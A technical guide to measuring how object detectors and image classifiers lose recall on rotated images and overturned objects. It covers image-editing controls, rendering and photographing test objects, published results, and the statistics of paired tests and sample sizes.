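Rotating a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel photograph by 30 degrees without cropping it requires a canvas of 2,203 by 1,895 pixels. If the detector then resizes the longer side to 640 pixels, a pedestrian originally 30 pixels wide becomes 8.7 pixels wide instead of 10. The drop in recall then includes the effect of the smaller size as well as the rotation. The tester can avoid this by keeping the scale fixed, or measure the effect of size by shrinking the upright photograph by the same factor.

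A quarter turn also changes a landscape photograph into a portrait one, and that format may be unfamiliar to the network too. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) separates the effect of rotation from that of format in five current models that work out camera positions from several photographs of a scene. When the researchers turned three of twelve photographs sideways, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.36 for Depth Anything 3 and by 0.03 for VGGT-Ω, the most robust model. They then cropped the three photographs to portrait format, so that turning them made them landscape. Every model was still less accurate than on the same crops upright, by 0.04 to 0.29.

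Rotating a photograph about its centre also moves every object that is not at the centre. A half turn takes a car from the bottom of the picture to the top, where street photographs rarely show cars. The tester can keep the object's position constant by cutting out a square centred on it and rotating that square.

The controls then allow a simple calculation. Suppose a detector gives these results on square crops with a circular mask:

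| Images | Recall |
|---|---|
| Upright, no mask | 92% |
| Upright, masked | 90% |
| Masked, turned 30° forward and back | 88% |
| Masked, turned 30° | 71% |
| Masked, turned 90° | 60% |

The mask causes a drop of 2 points and the double interpolation another 2. At 30 degrees, that leaves a drop of about 17 points due to the rotation itself. The quarter turn adds no blur, so the right baseline is the masked upright images, from which the drop is 30 points.

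### What rotation does to classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues compared one random change per image with the worst of several. They turned images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, and counted an image as correct in the worst-case rows only if the classifier was right every time. CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide. The figures are accuracies in percent:

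| Change to each image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random turn | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Worst of 31 turns | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| One random turn and shift | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of 10 random turns and shifts | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst of 775 turns and shifts | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The random rows estimate how often a classifier fails if the camera's angle varies randomly. The worst-case rows are more relevant if an attacker can choose the angle, or if a single failure in a sequence of frames is dangerous. Ten random tries were enough to find many of the failures. Training with random turns and shifts helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. It raised accuracy on the worst of 31 turns to 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on ImageNet.

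Larger angles do more damage. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, turned test images through the full circle in steps of one degree:

| Images | Upright | Average over all angles | Right at every angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 40.1% | 1.3% |
| Birds (CUB200) | 77.4% | 52.5% | 8.1% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 93.8% | 91.7% | 82.5% |

A close-up of a skin lesion has no right way up, so the training images already show lesions at many orientations. The small drop on these images suggests that interpolation alone does little harm at that image size. It may do more harm on CIFAR-10, whose images have fewer pixels.

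Researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on eight convolutional networks and a vision transformer, with a circular mask on all training and test images. They rotated the test images in steps of 2 degrees. Average accuracy on ImageNet was 73.0% on upright images and 50.1% over all angles. It was highest at 0 degrees, fell equally in both directions and was lowest at 135 and 225 degrees, as expected if convolution causes the drop. But the transformer's accuracy fell about as much as the others', from 69.1% to 45.9%, so convolution cannot be the only cause.

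The effect of rotation depended heavily on the training photographs. When the same eight convolutional designs were trained on photographs of cars, their accuracy fell from 86.7% to 16.5%, and they failed almost completely beyond 20 degrees of rotation. With cats and dogs, accuracy fell only from 74.1% to 48.3%. Pets lie down and tilt their heads, while cars in photographs are nearly always upright.

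Training on randomly turned images raised average accuracy over all angles on ImageNet from 50.1% to 64.0%, but the transformer gained only 4.4 points. The training also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on upright images from 76.5% to 69.2%, while raising its accuracy on turned images from 53.7% to 67.3%. ResNet-50's overall accuracy therefore improves only if more than 7.3/(7.3 + 13.6), or 35%, of the images in use are turned. It worked better to add a small network that estimated the angle, so that the program could turn the image back before classifying it. This method reached 71.6% on turned images, averaged over the nine classifiers.

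To rule out digital artefacts, the researchers printed seven photographs, turned the prints by hand and photographed each at twelve angles. The standard ResNet-50 classified 57% of these 84 pictures correctly, compared with 96% when the program first turned them back. Seven photographs is a small sample, but software had not rotated the prints, so interpolation or filler cannot have caused the failures.

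### Differences between images

The results of Engstrom and colleagues also show that failures concentrate on certain images. The classifier was right on all ten tries, each with a random rotation and shift, for 47.8% of the ImageNet photographs. If each try had an independent 63.4% chance of success, that share would be only about 1% (0.634¹⁰).

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, measured this concentration directly. They made random variants of each image by rotating it up to 30 degrees and shifting it up to 3 pixels, then calculated the share of variants that the classifier got right. The classifier recognised two bird photographs in their original form, but it got 49% of the variants right for one and 100% for the other. For 20% of the CIFAR-10 test images, it got fewer than half of the variants right.

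Much of this variation was common to different networks. For 60% of the CIFAR-10 images, the share differed by less than 20 percentage points between any two of the three networks that Zhong and colleagues tested. All three were convolutional, so the difficulty could come from the images or from a weakness the networks share.

A confident answer on the original image does not guarantee robustness. For one network on CIFAR-10, low confidence identified 1,218 of the images with a share below 75%, while disagreement among the answers to 15 variants identified 4,714. Checking for disagreement needs no labels, so a tester can use it to find weak images in a large unlabelled collection. The equivalent for a detector is to follow each object through the angles and record how often the detector finds it.

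### What rotation does to detectors

Shibata and colleagues created a version of COCO in which the photographs are rotated by arbitrary angles and the bounding boxes are drawn from the rotated masks. It has about 118,000 training photographs and 5,000 test photographs. Faster R-CNN, with its output layers trained on upright photographs, reached an mAP of only 15.8% on the rotated test set. Running the same detector on each test photograph and on copies of it rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, then merging the boxes, raised the mAP to 24.7%.

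The extra quarter turns ensure that one of the four copies is within 45 degrees of upright, but they do not remove blur or filler. Orientation must therefore account for much of the original loss.

They also retrained the output layers of six detectors on turned photographs and tried a change to how the backbone's feature maps are computed. The program ran the backbone on the photograph at 16 angles, turned the feature maps back and kept the strongest value at each position. The scores are mAP in percent, averaged over the angles in the test set:

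| Detector | Ordinary feature maps | Feature maps from 16 angles |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 24.6 | 30.0 |
| RetinaNet | 24.1 | 29.6 |
| FSAF | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| ATSS | 26.6 | 32.2 |
| YOLOF | 24.4 | 28.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 35.9 | 39.5 |

Every detector gained 3.6 to 5.6 points with the backbone's weights unchanged. The backbones could therefore extract useful features from these photographs but did so less well at some angles. Deformable DETR may have scored higher because it is more accurate at every angle, not because it is more robust.

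Niżeniec and colleagues tested newer detectors, from YOLOv5 to YOLO11, on pictures of workshop tools taken from above a robot's workspace. They trained the detectors on copies rotated by 15 to 147 degrees and tested them at six angles from 15 to 345 degrees. Rotated images were among those the detectors handled best, while strong noise and changes in brightness caused the most trouble. Three of the six test angles also occurred in training, so only the other three were new to the detectors. The program also shrank the rotated pictures to fit the frame, so the test doesn't separate the effect of rotation from the effect of size.

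They left rotation out of their tests on COCO, partly because the resulting loss of image quality might distort the results. They could have measured that loss by rotating the photographs and then rotating them back.

A test set without rotated images can make rotation training look useless. *CAppleNet* (2026) reports that training a YOLO11-based apple detector with random rotations of up to 15 degrees lowered its mAP on the ordinary test images from 0.921 to 0.912. Checking whether the training made the detector more robust to a tilted camera would require testing it on rotated images too.

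### A tilted camera or an overturned car

Rotating the whole image rotates the background along with the object, so the test simulates a tilted camera. It also works well for a camera above a plain workbench, where rotating the image looks much the same as rotating a tool on the bench.

Rotating the whole image is less suitable for testing how a detector handles a car lying on its roof. In a street photograph turned by 180 degrees, the car's wheels still touch the road and its shadow still lies beside them. In a real accident, the car's roof touches the road, its wheels point up, and the road and horizon are in their usual places. A detector that relies on the surroundings may respond quite differently to the two scenes.

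Testing with a rotated photograph can underestimate or overestimate how well a detector finds overturned cars. The detector may miss the car in the rotated photograph because a road at the top of the picture is unfamiliar, yet find an overturned car on a normal road. It may also find the car in the rotated photograph because the wheels are still against the road, but miss a real overturned car because its wheels are in the air.

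## Tests that rotate only the object

An overturned car lies on an upright road, so a realistic test has to turn the car and leave everything else in place. A tester can cut the object out of a photograph, turn it and paste it back. A tester can also render a 3D model in the new position or photograph a real object in that position. Pasting takes the least work but only turns the object within the image plane. Rendering can show any side, and photographs are the most realistic but take the most work.

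### Cutting out and pasting back

Pasting needs a photograph with a segmentation mask for the object, such as those in COCO:

1. Copy the pixels inside the mask.
2. Fill the hole with an inpainting network, which invents plausible background for a missing region.
3. Turn the copied pixels about the object's centre and paste them over the filled hole.
4. Draw the tight box around the turned mask.

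This requires little more than computing time. The result is less realistic than a photograph because the shading turns with the object. A car photographed in sunshine and turned by 180 degrees appears to be lit from below, and without its shadow it seems to float. Using photographs taken under an overcast sky reduces the lighting problem.

Pasting an object into a photograph can disturb a detector even without rotation. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an upright elephant at different places in a photograph of a living room. The detector missed the elephant in some places and labelled it a chair in another. With the elephant in some positions, the detector also missed a cup or a book elsewhere in the room.

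To measure this effect, they moved a pasted object across each of 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels and compared the boxes around the original objects before and after. The match score was the average IoU between old and new boxes of the same class, with missing and extra boxes counting as zero. The table gives the share of positions at which the score fell below a threshold:

| Positions included | Score below 0.5 | Score below 0.95 |
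|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the errors came from covering other objects, but some occurred without any overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that detectors mix an object's features with those of its surroundings. In one picture, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. The label was still wrong when they blanked everything outside the cat's box, but it changed to "cat" when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. The sharp edges that pasting creates may also contribute to the errors.

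*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) reports that inserted objects were more likely to cause errors when they were close to existing ones. A rotation test should therefore use objects that are well away from others.

The main control is to paste the object back upright. In its original position, the upright object covers the whole hole, while a turned object leaves some of the invented background visible. To avoid this difference, the tester can fill the combined area of the upright and turned outlines with invented background in both pictures before pasting the object. For an object of 200 by 50 pixels and a quarter turn, that area is 17,500 pixels. The object covers 10,000 of them, leaving 7,500 pixels of invented background visible in each picture.

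The review *Context in object detection* (2025) notes that blending can introduce artefacts, so both pictures also need the same blending along the edges. Rotating an object by anything other than quarter turns blurs it, so at those angles the upright copy should first be turned forward and back to blur it equally. If recall is then 92% on the untouched photographs, 89% on the upright pastes and 65% on the turned ones, editing accounts for 3 points of the drop and rotation for 24.

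Current detectors still have trouble with turned objects. *ContextShift* used this kind of editing to turn one object in each COCO photograph, then tested five detectors, including YOLO26, RF-DETR and D-FINE. Average precision on the turned objects fell to 0.57 times its original value, and the number of missed objects rose by 93.5%. Moving an object without turning it requires the same cutting, filling and pasting, but average precision fell only to 0.94 times its original value, so editing can explain only a small part of the loss. Inaccurate labels cannot explain all of it either, because the detectors also output fewer boxes, and that number does not depend on the labels.

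### Rendering 3D models

A rendering program calculates a picture from a 3D model, a camera position and light sources. The tester obtains a 3D model with a realistic surface, checks that the network recognises it in ordinary views, and then renders it in each position to be tested. Rendering also provides exact masks and boxes for the object. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of this kind, which lets users change an object's viewing angle, background, lighting or surface independently and see how the network's output changes. This test typically goes wrong when differences between renders and photographs affect the network more than the rotation does.

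Alcorn and colleagues took several precautions against this error in their experiment with the overturned school bus. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, made up of 20 vehicles and 10 other objects found in traffic scenes. The classifier Inception-v3 recognised 83.2% of the renders in ordinary views, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs. They also paired 116 renders with matching photographs, and judged that most of the renders could pass for photographs when shown alone.

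For the main test, they chose all three rotation angles at random from the full circle and placed the object at a random position in front of the camera, against a plain grey background. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right on only 3.09% of the images. Distance also contributed to the errors, since most of the correct answers came from objects near the camera. But Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-like objects, as expected if orientation matters.

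Drawing the three angles independently also makes some orientations too common. If roll turns a vehicle about its length, the vehicle's long axis is within 30 degrees of vertical in a third of the images, compared with 13% if all orientations were equally likely. A tester can sample evenly by drawing four numbers from a normal distribution and dividing each by the square root of the sum of their squares. The four resulting numbers form a random quaternion, which describes a rotation.

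To find out how small a turn can cause an error, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one angle at a time to 100 random values:

| Turn | Share of new poses misclassified | Smallest turn that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw (to the left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (onto one side) | 81% | 9.17° |

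All the figures are medians. The starting poses were random, so the table doesn't show that an 8-degree tilt makes the classifier mislabel an ordinary upright car.

Failures carried over to other networks. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. Much of this overlap is expected, because a classifier as weak as Inception-v3 would misclassify about 97% of random poses.

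YOLOv3's failure rate of 75.5% on the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified is more informative because it can be compared with baselines. On the same 13 objects, YOLOv3 failed on 6.2% of ordinary views and 19.0% of the random poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly. Among the misclassified poses, it recognised the school bus in 0.3% of images and the umbrella in 67.2%. The test checked YOLOv3's labels but not the positions of its bounding boxes.

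Alcorn and colleagues also collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and imitated them with renders. The classifier failed on 98.3% of the renders based on photographs with unusual views, but on only about 55% of those based on ordinary-looking photographs. Renders therefore reproduced failures caused by unusual poses better than other failures.

Test objects must differ from the training objects, because training on misclassified poses helped far less with new objects. AlexNet's error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for the 30 training objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven others.

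### Which turns are hardest

Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, isolated the effect of rotation better by turning 17 objects about one axis at a time without changing their distance. They compared accuracy on these views with accuracy on views within 10 degrees of upright. Across 38 classifiers, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, averaging 29.5. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar drops, while networks trained on very large image collections mostly had smaller ones.

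Accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees and higher for objects turned upside down. For out-of-plane rotation, one likely reason is that a quarter turn can hide the sides a network uses to recognise the object. For in-plane rotation, the argument from convolution implies a minimum near 135 degrees, so it does not explain this pattern. However, many of the 38 classifiers were not convolutional.

Abbas and Deny also compared rotating the object alone with rotating the whole image. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, but the best networks did better when it rotated with the object. A whole-image test can therefore be easier or harder than a test of the object alone, depending on the network.

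Several changes at once lower accuracy more than one change does. When Abbas and Deny changed both the orientation and the size of an object, accuracy was close to the product of the accuracies under each change alone. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time on turned objects and 90% on small ones should be right about 72% of the time on small turned objects. Testers can use this product as a first estimate for combinations they have no time to render.

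*Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) selected 100 objects from OmniObject3D, a collection of about 6,000 scanned objects in 190 categories. It discarded objects that look much the same from every side, removed poor scans, and narrowed down the rest by eye. The same steps suit a rotation test, except that a few symmetrical objects are worth keeping as controls.

### Photographing real objects

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to photograph household objects in unusual positions at home. The collection contains 50,000 images of 313 classes, and the instructions for each photograph controlled three things:

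- **Rotation.** A phone app showed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into one of 50 orientations. The worker turned the object to match.
- **Background.** The app assigned a kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom.
- **Viewpoint.** The worker photographed the object from above, from the side or at 45 degrees.

Choosing all three at random prevented a class from always appearing in the same room or position. The workers matched the requested orientation to within about 20 degrees, which is accurate enough to distinguish upright from overturned objects but too coarse to plot recall against angle.

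Each photograph took about 1.5 minutes, which cost 25 cents at the average wage of $10 an hour. Barbu and colleagues rejected 48% of the 95,824 images, so each usable one cost about 48 cents in wages. The most common fault was photographing a screen instead of a real object. The method works only for objects that people can safely turn by hand, which excludes cars.

Six classifiers released between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. People recognised about 95% of the objects. One classifier, ResNet-152, was about 20 points more accurate on the best rotations than on the worst. The same gap was 15 points for backgrounds and 15 points for viewpoints.

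Those three gaps are probably too large, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room, so at ResNet-152's accuracy of 29%, the standard error for one room is about 7 points. The best and worst of four equally difficult rooms would typically differ by more than 10 points by chance. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing conditions chosen in advance, such as upright and upside down.

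The largest recent models have closed the overall gap. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, tested their own models and Google's SigLIP 2, which learn from billions of images with captions and choose among written class names. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4 | 71.9 | 58.3 |
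| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 |

The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes, so the comparison is approximate. The small models still do worse on ObjectNet, which matters because detectors in vehicles often have to be small. A model can also average well over 50 rotations but do badly on a few of them. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports a different test, in which SigLIP 2 became much less accurate as the viewpoint moved far from the reference pictures, while DINOv3 generally did best.

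### Comparisons with people

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and networks the same test. Each rendered picture came with two possible names, so guessing would give 50%. Some of the people saw the picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise that interrupted further processing:

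| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Almost half of the unusual poses were ones that another network had failed on, which put the networks at a disadvantage. On the other poses, the five classifiers averaged 80.0% accuracy and people with unlimited time were nearly perfect. People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds made about as many errors as the classifiers, but on different pictures. For example, all five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall shape.

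Viewing time also affects any requirement based on human performance. When people saw images for 150 milliseconds, they lost almost 10 points on unusual poses, nearly twice the 5-point limit in the motorway requirement. A test with brief flashes could therefore exclude the views that matter. With unlimited time, people took about 2 seconds and lost nothing. A driver approaching an overturned lorry in daylight usually has at least that long, so the experiment should allow a similar time.

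The language models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. More recent tests focus on whether such models can tell how an object is oriented. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) reports that performance was 30% lower on tasks that involved rotating an object than on identifying a fixed pose. In *RotBench* (2025), leading models could usually tell when a whole picture was upside down but had trouble identifying quarter turns. A model can fail these tests and still recognise the object, so the tests do not replace a test of recall on turned objects.

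### Generated images

Image generators can produce a scene from a written description, without a 3D model or a photographer. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025) had 50,444 people judge 450 generated images and 149 photographs. How well people told the two apart depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of artefacts and whether a person had selected the generated images. A convincing picture can still have the wrong label, which is a more serious problem for a test.

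Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, built a set of 5,523 generated scenes to test detectors on objects in unusual company. They checked the labels with several other networks:

1. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a scene from a description that named every object.
2. SAM3, a segmentation network, looked for each object, and its masks supplied the boxes. If it failed to find one, the program tried again, up to three times in all.
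3. Two detectors, Grounding DINO and OWLv2, helped to find objects that nobody had asked for. The program then discarded the scene or excluded that region from scoring.

Only 44.6% of the generated scenes passed. Blinded studies with people confirmed that faults in the images did not cause the differences in accuracy.

In rotation tests, the program discards a picture if SAM3 fails to recognise the overturned car. The remaining pictures show cars that at least one neural network could find, so the detector under test may look better than it is. Automatic checks can also be too lenient. In *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026), Grounding DINO found 88% to 98% of the target objects in every set of generated training images, including the set that produced the worst detector.

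People therefore need to check the labels, especially on images that a network gets wrong. *DILLEMA* (2025), which describes a tool for altering test images, reports that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images still matched their labels, but only 82.7% of the images that a classifier got wrong still matched theirs. A tester who checked only a random sample would have counted many mislabeled images as failures of the classifier.

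Generated images are good enough to supply varied backgrounds and suggest failures worth investigating. They are less suitable for measuring recall at a stated angle, because a written description controls the angle only loosely. Generators that take a 3D box as input offer more control. *MObI* (2025) describes one that replaced 372 objects in driving scenes. A detector found the new objects with small errors, and the boxes around the other objects hardly changed. The new objects were in ordinary positions, though, so a tester would have to repeat the check with overturned ones.

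### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the rotation brings other sides of the object into view:

- **If it does not**, as with vehicles seen from a drone or tools on a flat bench, paste the object and include the upright control.
- **If it does**, as with most overturned vehicles, render 3D models on photographed or generated backgrounds. With 30 vehicle models, the 36 overturned views in the motorway requirement need 1,080 renders, and the upright comparisons at 12 headings need another 360.
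- **If people can safely turn the object by hand**, photograph it, unless the test needs exact angles.

If an important decision depends on results from pasted or rendered images, the tester should first confirm them on real photographs. Photographs of overturned vehicles could come from accident reports or scrapyards. Fifty are enough for a rough check. If recall is 60%, the standard error is 7 points, so the tester can distinguish it from 90%, but not reliably from 70%.

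## Measuring the effect and checking whether the architecture causes it

A rotation test shows whether the detector found each object at each angle. Before looking for the cause of a drop in recall, the tester has to work out how large the drop is and whether chance could explain it.

### Recall at each angle

The basic result is a curve of recall against angle. The tester should use the same confidence threshold at every angle and also count false detections, because a detector can keep recall high by predicting too many boxes.

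A single summary number can hide very different curves. Suppose three detectors each process 100 objects at ten angles, and each has an average recall of 80%:

| What the detector misses | Average recall | Recall at the worst angle | Objects found at every angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 objects at every angle | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Each object at two angles, which vary from object to object | 80% | 80% | 0% |
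| Every object at the same two angles | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The detector in the top row misses 20 objects for some reason other than rotation. The detector in the bottom row cannot detect objects at two of the angles.

Average recall estimates how often the detector succeeds in use only if the tester weights the angles by how often they occur. Suppose recall is 75% at 90 and 270 degrees and 80% at 180 degrees. If 30% of overturned cars lie at 90 degrees, 30% at 270 and 40% at 180, the expected recall on overturned cars is 0.3 × 75% + 0.3 × 75% + 0.4 × 80% = 77%. Recall at the worst angle shows whether the detector is unreliable in any position. This matters more for a car lying on a motorway than for a parked car filmed by a drone. The car on the motorway stays at the same angle for every approaching driver, whereas the drone turns as it flies and films the parked car at many angles, so one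 bad angle does less harm.

Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, compared ways of scoring invariance in image classifiers. A common strict score gives an image 1 if the answer stays the same at every rotation angle and 0 otherwise, then averages over the images. A more lenient score averages the share of angles at which the answer stays the same. Liao and colleagues picked twelve classifiers with almost the same strict score for rotations of up to 15 degrees and, after a closer look, labelled only five as invariant.

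For that closer look, they compared every pair of angles, not just each angle with 0 degrees. In one network, the signals in the last convolutional layer differed more between 0 and 15 degrees than between −15 and 15 degrees, although the second pair is twice as far apart. Interpolation could explain this, since it blurs both rotated copies but not the original.

### Objects lost and objects gained

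Because the test uses the same objects upright and turned, the tester can compare them one by one. Suppose a detector finds 380 of 400 objects upright and 300 of them at 90 degrees:

| | Found at 90° | Missed at 90° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found upright | 290 | 90 | 380 |
| Missed upright | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Recall falls from 95% to 75%, a drop of 20 percentage points. Of the 380 objects found upright, 90 (24%) are lost on rotation. Reporting both figures is useful because a poor detector has less recall to lose. If a detector finds only 100 of the 400 objects upright and none of them at 90 degrees, recall drops by just 25 points, but the share lost is 100%.

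The detector also gained ten objects, which it found only after the turn. Some objects have confidence scores close to the threshold, so almost any change to the image can make them appear or disappear. McNemar's test checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than such instability would explain. It ignores the 300 objects whose result did not change. If rotation had no overall effect, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the tester would expect 50 losses with a standard deviation of 5. The actual 90 losses are 8 standard deviations above that. McNemar's statistic is the square of this number:

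(90 − 10)² / (90 + 10) = 64.

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation here. With fewer than about 25 changed objects, the approximation is poor, and the tester should calculate the probability exactly by treating each change as a fair coin toss. For example, eight losses and one gain have a two-sided probability of 20/512, or 3.9%.

Pairing matters most when the same objects are difficult at both angles. Suppose another detector finds 320 of the 400 objects upright and 300 turned. It loses 25 objects when they are turned and gains 5. McNemar's statistic is 400/30, or 13.3, clearly significant. A tester who treated the upright and turned pictures as two unrelated sets would get a drop of 5 points with a standard error of 2.9, and would wrongly conclude that the drop could easily be chance.

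### How many objects to test

For n objects, of which the detector loses b and gains c, the standard error of the drop in recall is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With 90 losses and 10 gains, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 15.5 to 24.5 points.

The same formula helps in choosing how many pairs to test. The motorway requirement allowed a drop of at most 5 points after adding 1.645 standard errors. Suppose a detector really loses 5% of vehicles and gains 2% when they lie on their side, a drop of 3 points. With 360 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points and the upper limit is 5.3, so the detector typically fails even though its true drop is acceptable. It needs about 470 pairs for a 50% chance of passing and about 1,070 for an 80% chance.

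These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. Several angles of one object are not, because an object that is dark, small or partly hidden tends to be difficult at all of them. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between results for the same object. With m results per object, the test is worth only as much as

(total number of results) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. For 400 objects at 24 angles and a ρ of 0.3, the 9,600 results are worth about 1,215. If average recall is 80%, its standard error is 1.1 points and not the 0.4 that a simple calculation would give.

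New objects therefore add more information than new angles. With 30 vehicle models at 12 headings each and a ρ of 0.2, the 360 results carry as much information as 112 independent ones. Doubling the number of headings raises this to 129, while doubling the number of models raises it to 225.

In practice, the tester doesn't need to know ρ. Resampling by object, a form of the bootstrap, takes the correlation into account automatically:

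1. Draw 400 objects at random from the 400 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each object drawn, take its results at all 24 angles together.
3. Calculate the recall curve, the average and any other score from this new set.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

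If several objects come from the same photograph, or many pictures show the same 3D model, the tester should draw whole photographs or models instead.

Testing many angles and reporting the worst can exaggerate the effect of rotation. In a test with 15-degree steps, comparing each of the 23 turned angles with upright at the 5% level would give a 69% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons were independent. The lowest of many uncertain recall figures is also likely to be too low. The tester can choose a few angles in advance, such as the 135 degrees that the argument from convolution predicts, or find the worst angle on half of the objects and measure recall at that angle on the other half.

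### When the detector misses nothing

A test without failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. This limit is 1.0% for 300 passes and, in general, close to 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 passes without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

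The passes have to be independent here too. If the detector finds each of 25 overturned cars at all 12 headings, the 300 views count as only 25 passes, one per car. This gives a limit of 11% for the share of car models on which the detector fails at one or more of these headings. The limit applies only to the kinds of car, light and distance from which the tester drew the sample.

### Four possible causes

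If the drop is real, it could come from the test images, the training data, the augmentation or the architecture, and the tester can check some of these without retraining.

- **Test images.** The controls from the earlier tests, such as turning a photograph forward and back or pasting an object back upright, show how much recall falls because of the editing. Loose box labels can also produce false failures.
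- **Training data.** Count the rotated examples of each class. If recall falls little for classes with many rotated examples and a lot for classes with few, the data are probably part of the cause.
- **Augmentation.** Look at a sample of the images that the training program actually produces. Rotation may be switched off, limited to 15 degrees or combined with loose boxes.
- **Architecture.** Turn some training images and check whether the detector's feature maps turn with them. If they do not, the weakness exists inside the network, but the training data may still be the reason why the network never learned to compensate.

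It is therefore hard to tell from a finished detector whether the data or the architecture causes the effect. Finding out requires changing one while keeping the other the same.

### A two-by-two experiment

The simplest such experiment is to train a convolutional detector and one of another design, each with and without rotation augmentation. The table shows five possible outcomes, using invented numbers. Each number is the drop in recall from upright to 90 degrees, in percentage points.

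| Explanation that fits | Convolutional, no rotation | Convolutional, with rotation | Other design, no rotation | Other design, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30 | 5 | 29 | 5 |
| Architecture | 30 | 27 | 6 | 5 |
| Both, and either remedy works | 30 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Both, and only the two remedies together work | 30 | 25 | 29 | 5 |
| Something else | 30 | 28 | 29 | 28 |

If the training data cause the gap, training on rotated images closes it in both designs, and changing the design alone doesn't help. If the architecture causes it, the convolutional detector hardly improves with rotated images, while the other design does well without them.

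If each remedy works on its own, the weakness is a tendency. This outcome is expected if the other design is a group-equivariant network. If the remedies work only in combination, the other design can learn from rotated images but the convolutional one cannot, at least not from this many. If nothing helps, the tester should recheck the test images and the components that all four detectors share, such as non-maximum suppression.

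A convolutional detector that fails to improve may need more training. Measuring its recall on the rotated training images helps to check this. If it finds those objects but misses new ones, it needs more varied examples. If it misses even the objects it trained on, longer training or a larger network might help. If neither does, the architecture is more likely to be the cause.

The result is easier to interpret if the other design differs only in the suspected property, as when group-equivariant filters replace the ordinary ones and everything else stays the same. A transformer differs from a convolutional network in many ways, and it also has no built-in link between orientations. If both show the same drop, the drop is not specific to convolution, but an architecture with such a link might still have prevented it.

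All four detectors should learn from the same photographs for the same number of steps, have about the same number of weights and reach similar recall on upright objects. Each also needs several training runs, because runs that differ only in their random starting weights can give different results. Suppose the drop has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. With five runs per detector, or 20 in all, each average in the table has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.9 points.

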